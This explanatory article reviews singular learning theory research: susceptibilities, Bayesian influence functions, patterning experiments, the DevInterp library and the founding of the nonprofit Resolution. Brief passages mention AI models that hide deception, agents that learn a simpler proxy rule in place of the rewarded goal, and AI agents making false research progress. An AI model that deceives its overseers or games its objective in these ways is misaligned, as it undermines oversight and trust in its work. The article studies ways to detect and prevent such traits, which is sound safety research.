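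The analysis had no information about which heads belonged together, so recovering the circuit four times is good evidence that the matrix reflects real organisation. But Baker and colleagues could recognise the circuit only because earlier work had identified its heads, and it appeared in a very small part of the variance. The paper was accepted at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Its detailed results come from one tiny architecture doing next-token prediction, and Baker and colleagues did not test any behaviour relevant to safety. The method is expensive because each component needs its own sampling run. Measuring every head at one checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

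### From an embryo to a spectrum

Revealing a structure nobody knew about would be a stronger test of susceptibilities. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same small model through training. Each token in context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers treated each token's 16 values as a point and plotted the points with UMAP, an algorithm that flattens high-dimensional data while trying to keep neighbours together.

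By the end of training, the points formed a long, thin body, which they called the "rainbow serpent", with different kinds of token in different regions. Early in training, the kinds were mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit was forming, the body thickened and repeated sequences moved to one side. Over the same steps, the second principal component's share of the variance among those tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the way the points were plotted doesn't alone explain the thickening.

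The new finding was a "spacing fin", made of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin had more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues inferred that the model had developed some way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but did not work out the mechanism. The overall layout was similar in all four training runs. The fin's importance may be partly due to the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, which often left spaces as separate tokens. The study extends the method from a known circuit to a new candidate, but it uses the same tiny model, and the new structure has no evident bearing on safety.

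In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, the 14-million-parameter member of a family of open language models. They measured 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text, and linked each token to its nearest neighbours in susceptibility space. Using a clustering algorithm, they found 510 groups of tokens with many links inside the group and few leading out.

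Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and one that marks italics. Others group different tokens, such as the letters h, u and y when they serve as variables after a multiplication sign. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted over 90% of their members.

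Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the grouping. They break the data distribution down into "modes", patterns that explain why certain tokens follow certain contexts. A token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to these modes, minus a constant. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they end up close together. Nobody can compute the modes of real text exactly, so the link between a particular cluster and a mode remains a hypothesis.

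As a check, the researchers compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many rarely active parts. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature, which shows that the two methods find some of the same structure. The unmatched clusters are not necessarily errors, because the features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and the two methods divide the data differently.

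The evidence on larger models is mixed. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M still held together in models of 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, while random groups did not. But when they searched the larger models for clusters from scratch, they found only 241 to 358. A larger model should respond to more patterns, so the lower count probably reflects weaker measurement. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in high dimensions. The clusters they describe concern grammar, mathematics and code, and they did not test for anything like deception.

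### Bayesian influence functions

Influence functions address a more specific question: how would the model's output on one input change if a particular training example counted for slightly more? The usual method begins at a minimum of the training loss, where the slope is zero. Extra weight on example i tilts the landscape, and the minimum moves until the slope is zero again. With a single parameter, it moves by the slope of the example's loss divided by the curvature of the landscape, in the direction that lowers the example's loss. With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix, the Hessian H, and dividing by it means inverting it. The influence on a quantity φ is

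−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i and ∇φ is the slope of φ.

Some directions at a neural network's minimum are flat, with zero curvature, so the formula would divide by zero. The Hessian of a billion-parameter model also has a billion rows and columns. Practical methods therefore add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature and approximate the Hessian. EK-FAC, a leading method, approximates it layer by layer.

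Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaced the moving minimum with the average over a posterior. By the same reasoning as for susceptibilities, the influence of example i on the loss of another example j is −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ). They estimated this covariance without the Hessian, by using SGLD to sample weights near the trained model and recording both losses at each sample. If weight changes that raise the loss on one example also raise it on the other, giving the first example more weight in training should lower the loss on the second.

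The new formula still involves some arbitrary choices. When the loss landscape is well behaved, its leading term is the old formula with damping, and the strength of SGLD's pull towards the trained weights is the damping constant. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to set that strength or the sampling temperature, and both are part of the definition of what they measure.

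To test accuracy, Kreer and colleagues retrained an image classifier with about 2 million parameters 100 times on random parts of its data. They scored each method by how well the losses it predicted correlated with the actual losses. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with small data sets and slightly worse with large ones, and both beat two simpler methods. EK-FAC was about five times faster. The scores varied widely between repetitions of the whole experiment. Kreer and colleagues concluded that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of single examples.

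The Bayesian method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on 100 random subsets of Wikipedia text, and the correlation was 0.110 for the Bayesian method, 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a simple comparison of gradients. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, but 0.110 was the Bayesian method's best result from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect to close it.

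The Bayesian method's speed advantage appeared with larger models. On the largest Pythia models timed, up to 2.8 billion parameters, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used similar GPU memory, in a comparison with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. EK-FAC becomes more competitive as the number of queries grows, because most of its running time goes to a preparatory step that can be reused. The Bayesian method also gives the influence of every token on every other token in the same run. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three".

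Those links are plausible, but retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the scores were not tested against the effect of removing data. The method's large savings are on models where its accuracy is unknown, and on the one language model where Kreer and colleagues measured accuracy, it was less accurate than the older methods. None of the experiments traced a harmful behaviour to the training data behind it.

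### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the susceptibility calculation backwards. If h is now a list of small changes in the weight of different training data, and μ is a list of measurements such as the average φ_C of each head, then

dμ = χ dh,

where χ is the response matrix, turned so that each head has a row and each piece of data a column. To produce a wanted change in μ, one solves for dh:

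dh = χ† dμ.

The symbol χ† is the pseudoinverse. There are usually far more pieces of data than measurements, so many changes in the data would have the same effect, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one.

Suppose one unit of data A shifts head 1 by 2 and leaves head 2 alone, while one unit of data B shifts only head 2, by 0.1. By the formula, shifting head 2 by 1 takes 10 units of B. This limits the method, because the relation holds only for small changes to the data, and a structure that responds weakly needs a large one. If no available data affect a structure, the method cannot change it.

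The first experiment targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. Wang and Murfet scored training tokens on the second principal component, which had picked out the circuit, and changed how much the strongest induction tokens counted in the loss. They trained four models at each of four weights: 0, 1 (ordinary training), 2 and 4. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at weight 0 and formed earlier than usual at weights 2 and 4. The ordinary models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those at weight 4 often had three.

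These results show that the chosen data matter for the circuit, and they do so by intervening, where earlier work had only observed models over training. They are a weaker test of the formula, because anyone who knows what induction heads do could pick repeated sequences by hand, and a model that never has to predict them is unlikely to develop the circuit. Setting the weight to 0 also changed the model's responses to numbers and parts of words, and the ordinary models still had the lowest loss on the original data. Computing the scores took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

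The result of the second experiment was harder to predict by common sense. Li, Saphra and colleagues had trained small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. Their training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting (Nested) or by only comparing the two counts (Equal-Count). Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a Nested model rejects them and scores near 1, while an Equal-Count model accepts them and scores near 0.

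When two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 examples in models that had learned each rule, and two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings, which would be correct without two extra closing parentheses, seemed likely to make Nested more complex. "Almost equal" strings, which are off by two in their counts and tend to close parentheses too early, seemed likely to make Equal-Count more complex. Both rules reject both types, so adding them does not directly reveal the right answer. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

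| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean score on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards Nested | 0.497 |

With extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. The LLC changed as intended, rising for Nested and hardly moving for Equal-Count. With extra "almost equal" strings, the models shifted toward Nested as intended, but the LLC of Equal-Count did not rise as it should have. The LLC fell for both solutions, and more for Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a formula that assumes tiny changes.

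This is the most direct evidence so far that SLT's measurements can be used to guide training, because the researchers used them to choose the data and then saw both predicted shifts. It also supports the assumption that SGD tends towards solutions with high posterior probability, though the added strings could have affected SGD in some other way. The shift towards the cruder rule was larger, and pushing models towards proper nesting only partly worked.

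For alignment, Wang and Murfet imagine using training data to make unwanted solutions more complex. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching cheese that usually lies in a corner may learn to go to the corner because that rule is simpler. Different data might make that rule more complex than going to the cheese. They call such uses prospective. In the parentheses task, they already had trained models of both solutions to measure, but a developer worried about hidden deception may have no confirmed example of either solution. They experimented only on small transformers and did not test whether the method changes any safety-relevant behaviour.

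### The agenda in a 2025 survey

A 2025 survey of technical AI safety covers this work under the heading *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*. The entry still resembles the 2023 agenda. It describes tools for detecting and interpreting structural shifts during training, in the hope of predicting dangerous capabilities and intervening early against deception or misaligned values. It does not mention choosing data to build a desired structure.

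The survey estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work in the area. This includes people outside the SLT programme, since the survey also lists work on learning dynamics by unrelated groups, such as a study of how linguistic representations emerge during pretraining.

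## 2026: the library, the site and the merger into Resolution

Timaeus distributes its measuring tools as DevInterp, an open-source Python library that other researchers can run on their own models. Version 1, from 2024, was mainly for estimating the LLC. Snell, Wind and colleagues (2026) describe version 2.0 in *DevInterp*. This version adds susceptibilities and Bayesian influence functions, which Timaeus had developed as internal code.

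### One sampling run, several measurements

To estimate an LLC, a user supplies a trained model, a data set of text already split into tokens, and a few settings. The library's own example uses these:

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.001 | How far the weights move at each SGLD step |
| nβ | 30 | How strongly the sampling favours low loss |
| Chains | 4 | The number of independent sampling runs |
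| Draws | 200 | The number of samples kept from each chain |

The call therefore collects 800 samples. It returns an overall LLC, an LLC for each chain, and the loss at every step, so the user can check that the chains agree and that the loss levelled off.

The nβ of 30 is far below the value given by the rule Lau and colleagues used, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. At 30 the sampler can move further from the trained weights, to points where the loss is much higher. In theory λ does not depend on nβ, but in practice the estimates do, so comparing LLCs measured at different values of nβ is risky.

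In version 1 of the library, users attached a small piece of code for each measurement, which ran during sampling. Version 2.0 stores the loss on every token at every draw and calculates the measurements afterwards. The LLC depends only on the average of those losses, and influence functions depend only on how they vary together, so one run is enough for both. Susceptibilities still need a separate run for each component.

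The models the library supports have also changed. In *Welcome to devinterp's documentation!*, Van Wingerden, Hoogland and Wang (2024) told users that transformers would work only if wrapped in a few extra lines of code. Version 2.0 is built for language models that predict the next token, and it expects texts of equal length. It can isolate individual heads and layers in more than 85 types of model from Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. Users studying image classifiers must write their own code to evaluate the loss.

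### How far to trust an estimate

Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in version 1 of *DevInterp*, warned that LLC estimation was "more of an art than a science" and would take "some time and pain" to get working. The description of version 2.0 omits that warning, but Snell and colleagues still caution that all sampling is sensitive to its settings, and they point users to a guide on choosing them.

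Rohan Hitchcock and Hoogland measured this sensitivity in *From Global to Local*, first released in July 2025. They ran five samplers on deep linear networks at many step sizes. Every sampler gave the right LLC on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs broke down numerically at those step sizes. The versions based on RMSProp and Adam were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by LLC more accurately, which matters more than the exact values to researchers who follow one model through training.

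Hitchcock and Hoogland preferred RMSProp partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all, whereas plain SGLD can return a wrong value that looks reasonable. They saw the same pattern in a four-layer language model, where RMSProp gave consistent LLC curves and SGLD did not, although nobody knows the true values there.

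Hitchcock and Hoogland also made the test more precise by constructing network settings whose exact LLC they could calculate. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest LLC that any optimal setting of a network could have, which is only a lower bound for the particular setting they sampled around. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the samplers' errors depend on how degenerate the setting is. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical settings but too low at the most degenerate ones, while those from the RMSProp and Adam versions were too high at typical settings. If a network becomes more degenerate during training, part of the measured change in its LLC could therefore be sampler error.

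No theorem guarantees that these samplers work on such landscapes. Existing guarantees hold only if the slope of the loss grows no faster than distance, which is not the case for degenerate networks. Take the loss w⁴, whose slope is 4w³, and a step size of 0.01. A downhill step from w = 10 lands at −30, and the next lands at 1,050. The same rule behaves well near the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland call it an open theoretical problem why the samplers succeed at local measurement.

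### Learning the subject

The learning pages linked from the DevInterp website set out two reading paths. On the applied path, a newcomer reads at least the short summaries of the main papers and then starts estimating LLCs. The library has example notebooks for this, including one on grokking and one on calibrating the sampler. This path requires much less mathematics than the other, but a beginner can easily get an estimate from the library without knowing whether to trust it.

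The theoretical path begins with Carroll's series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* and a set of exercises by Zach Furman, which readers are told to work through with pen and paper. More advanced readers go on to Watanabe's 2022 survey and his 2009 monograph, known as the Grey Book, which contains the detailed proofs. The summit recordings cover much of the same background.

Timaeus also kept a dated list of its papers, posts and recorded talks. Its January 2026 entries included a paper that extends the study of learning stages to reinforcement learning. Timaeus relied on online seminars and the DevInterp Discord server for discussion. Library users could also ask for help on the server.

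### From Timaeus to Resolution

In June 2026 the leaders of Timaeus and several of its researchers joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to found a nonprofit called Sequent. The institute is a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Two weeks later the founders discovered that a startup was already using the name, so they renamed the nonprofit Resolution. The new name refers partly to resolution of singularities, the theorem that much of SLT depends on.

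Geoffrey Irving leads the organisation. He had been the institute's chief scientist and had earlier helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. The founders include Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden. In its launch post, Resolution argued that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, and that the AI companies' methods were unlikely to make anyone confident, before training such a system, that things would go well. Those methods may work in tests, but developers don't know when they will fail. The founders wanted principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well under controlled conditions to behave well outside them too.

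They knew of no single approach that was likely to succeed, so they planned to pursue many at once and automate as much of the research as possible. They thought theory would help with automation, since a proof gives researchers a second way to catch false progress by AI agents. A large organisation could share ideas faster and afford the security needed for access to the most advanced models. They stayed outside the AI companies partly because, if they found only obstacles, "we might need to yell".

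SLT is one part of this plan. The founders say it might supply "the knobs", meaning the points in training where an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but not the right settings for them. For the settings they look to scalable oversight, which studies how people can judge the work of systems more capable than themselves, for example by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. But a training method that rewards honest answers in theory is of little use if training never reaches the honest solution. The founders hope learning theory can show which solutions training does reach.

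This role for SLT is more modest than the 2023 agenda suggested, and I think more plausible. None of the experiments with susceptibilities or patterning establishes what a model ought to value.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, granted Resolution $160 million. Resolution describes $108 million as the base, which includes a small budget for grants to others, and $52 million as conditional on its hiring success and need for computing power. The confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving was the only funder at the start.

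The grant is much larger than the roughly $2.5 million Timaeus had for 2025, but it has to cover all of Resolution's research areas. By August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff. It aims for 40 to 80 by mid-2028. It has since added a team for agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the new members said that joining did not mean endorsing all the organisation's other work.

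### A machine-checked foundation

In October, Resolution published a formal proof of resolution of singularities in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Heisuke Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964. It lets mathematicians replace a shape that has singular points, such as crossings and cusps, with a smooth one, which reduces many questions to the smooth case (*Resolution of singularities*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics).

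SLT needs it for the volume law. The minima of a neural network's loss can form very complicated shapes, and it isn't obvious that the volume of the low-loss region around them follows a power law at all. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that new coordinates exist in which the loss, up to a factor that never reaches zero, is just a product of powers,

u₁^(2k₁) · u₂^(2k₂) · …

The change of coordinates also stretches volumes, by a factor that behaves like |u₁|^(h₁) · |u₂|^(h₂) · … The volume is then easy to calculate, and λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) among the coordinates that appear in the loss.

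The two losses from the start of the subject show how this works. The cross-shaped loss w₁²·w₂² is already a product of powers, with each k equal to 1 and each h equal to 0, so λ = 1/2. The tie between the two coordinates produces the logarithmic factor. The loss w₁² + w₂² is not a product, but putting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns it into u₁²(1 + u₂²). The bracket is never zero, so it doesn't affect the power. The substitution stretches areas by |u₁|, which makes h₁ = 1 and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as the area of the disc also gave. (A second substitution, with the roles of w₁ and w₂ exchanged, covers the rest of the plane.)

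Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reported how Resolution did it. A researcher worked with AI agents on a short plan that people could follow and a detailed 112-page one, divided into small steps based on the existing literature. One agent then managed others that worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. They produced about 600,000 lines in about a week, at an estimated token cost of $135,000.

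The theorem was already known, and its formal proof does not provide a way to compute the LLC of a transformer. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a large network is intractable in general. However, AI agents can now build on the formal proof to prove further results and have a computer check them. Resolution has already used it to extend parts of SLT. It next hopes to improve patterning by understanding sampling better. A theorem on why local sampling works would fill the gap that Hitchcock and Hoogland identified, though the step from Bayesian learning to SGD would remain.

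### Checking the LLC against a known circuit

Researchers had already applied SLT's methods to language models with several billion parameters, but nobody had compared the results at that scale with a mechanism identified another way. In November, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) made this comparison in Pythia-1B, whose developers had released 154 checkpoints. Ji, Wang and Sun, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether the components that matter most to a task are also the ones whose weights are most tightly constrained.

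The task was to close nested brackets of several types in the right order. Pythia-1B chose the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time. Ji and colleagues first looked for the circuit without using SLT, by disabling components and tracing how information passed between them. They assigned roles to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs (the layers between the attention layers). Some of these components keep a record of the brackets still open. Removing that record cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size hardly affected it.

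Ji and colleagues then measured the loss landscape around each component. With standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. A stronger pull towards the trained weights preserved the predictions, but then the pull determined almost everything about the samples. Earlier LLC estimates at this scale could therefore have been stable without being local, which is a serious problem. Ji and colleagues avoided it by accepting only samples that left the predictions almost unchanged.

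At the final checkpoint, the ranking of the 144 components by LLC had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions changed when a component was disabled. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation was only 0.16. The circuit was identified on artificial strings, so it may not be the one that handles brackets in ordinary text, but a monitoring tool would have to work on ordinary text.

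For the whole of training, they compared changes in importance from one checkpoint to the next with changes in three measurements. The figures are median correlations, after allowing for changes in overall loss, weight size and training time:

| Measurement | With the component's own importance | With the model-wide trend in importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature of the loss | 0.51 | 0.50 |
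| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature follows importance, but it follows the trend of the whole model almost as well, so it reveals little about which component is changing. Sensitivity to scaling does far better, which is unsurprising because scaling a component's output slightly is a mild form of disabling it.

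The number of constrained directions, which is closest to what λ is meant to measure, was specific to the component, but for the 26 circuit components the correlation was just 0.09. The formula for a bowl-shaped loss explains why. Each direction adds ½ · s/(1 + s) to the LLC estimate, where s is its curvature multiplied by the inverse temperature and by the square of the sampling radius. A direction with s = 0.01 adds 0.005 and one with s = 100 adds 0.495. If training doubles the curvature of the second direction, its contribution rises only to 0.498. A circuit that strengthens along directions that are already constrained can therefore become much more important with almost no change in the LLC.

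The count also has no natural stopping point as the inverse temperature rises. Over the highest range they examined, multiplying it by 100 raised the estimate about fifteenfold, as weaker and weaker directions came to count as constrained. An LLC at this scale therefore means little without the temperature used to measure it.

Measuring components one at a time also misses redundancy. The eight heads in the first layer can substitute for one another, and changes in their summed curvature had almost no relation to changes in the effect of disabling all eight together (0.03). The wandering SGLD estimates still tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket (0.46), which none of the local measurements did.

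Ji and colleagues tested one model on one synthetic task. In that setting, they found a real correspondence between the loss landscape and the circuit, but it was weak for the 2023 agenda's goal of noticing a particular mechanism as it forms.

### Reception in 2026

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving called the Resolution grant its largest ever for AI safety. It had decided to make bigger grants more quickly and to "bet big from the start" on teams in which it had high conviction. It described Resolution as a new organisation, led by Irving, that would scale up rigorous alignment research. Coefficient Giving was judging the people and the general approach, and SLT only indirectly.

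Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had welcomed the launch in June. He wrote in *Import AI 461* that today's methods are roughly adequate because companies can observe failures and fix them, but that better ones will be necessary if AI systems begin to build their own successors. He also valued having an independent group that could raise the alarm about the companies. In October he treated the formal proof as a sign that AI had made some mathematics cheap enough for a safety organisation to use routinely. He did not discuss the mathematics itself or assess whether SLT was the right theory to build on.

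Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) published the fullest outside assessment of the LLC in November, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety. They accept the LLC as a measure of a model's effective complexity that can distinguish models with the same training loss. They call the match between LLC curves and stages of development the programme's central experimental result. Saphra, whose 2023 essay had anticipated part of the agenda, is a co-author.

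But they call the evidence "largely retrospective", because researchers detect a transition and match it to a known event only after training. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues make the same criticism of nearly every proposed early-warning signal based on a model's internals. They also cite experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually but together produced a sudden improvement, so performance can change sharply without a sharp change in any one component.

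The survey lists developmental interpretability as one of six main orientations in the field, with scientific explanation as the orientation's primary goal rather than predicting or changing what models do. It assigns those practical aims to another orientation, "Interpretability Across Time". This division fits most published results on the LLC, but not the patterning experiments or the founders' hope of stopping dangerous traits before they form.
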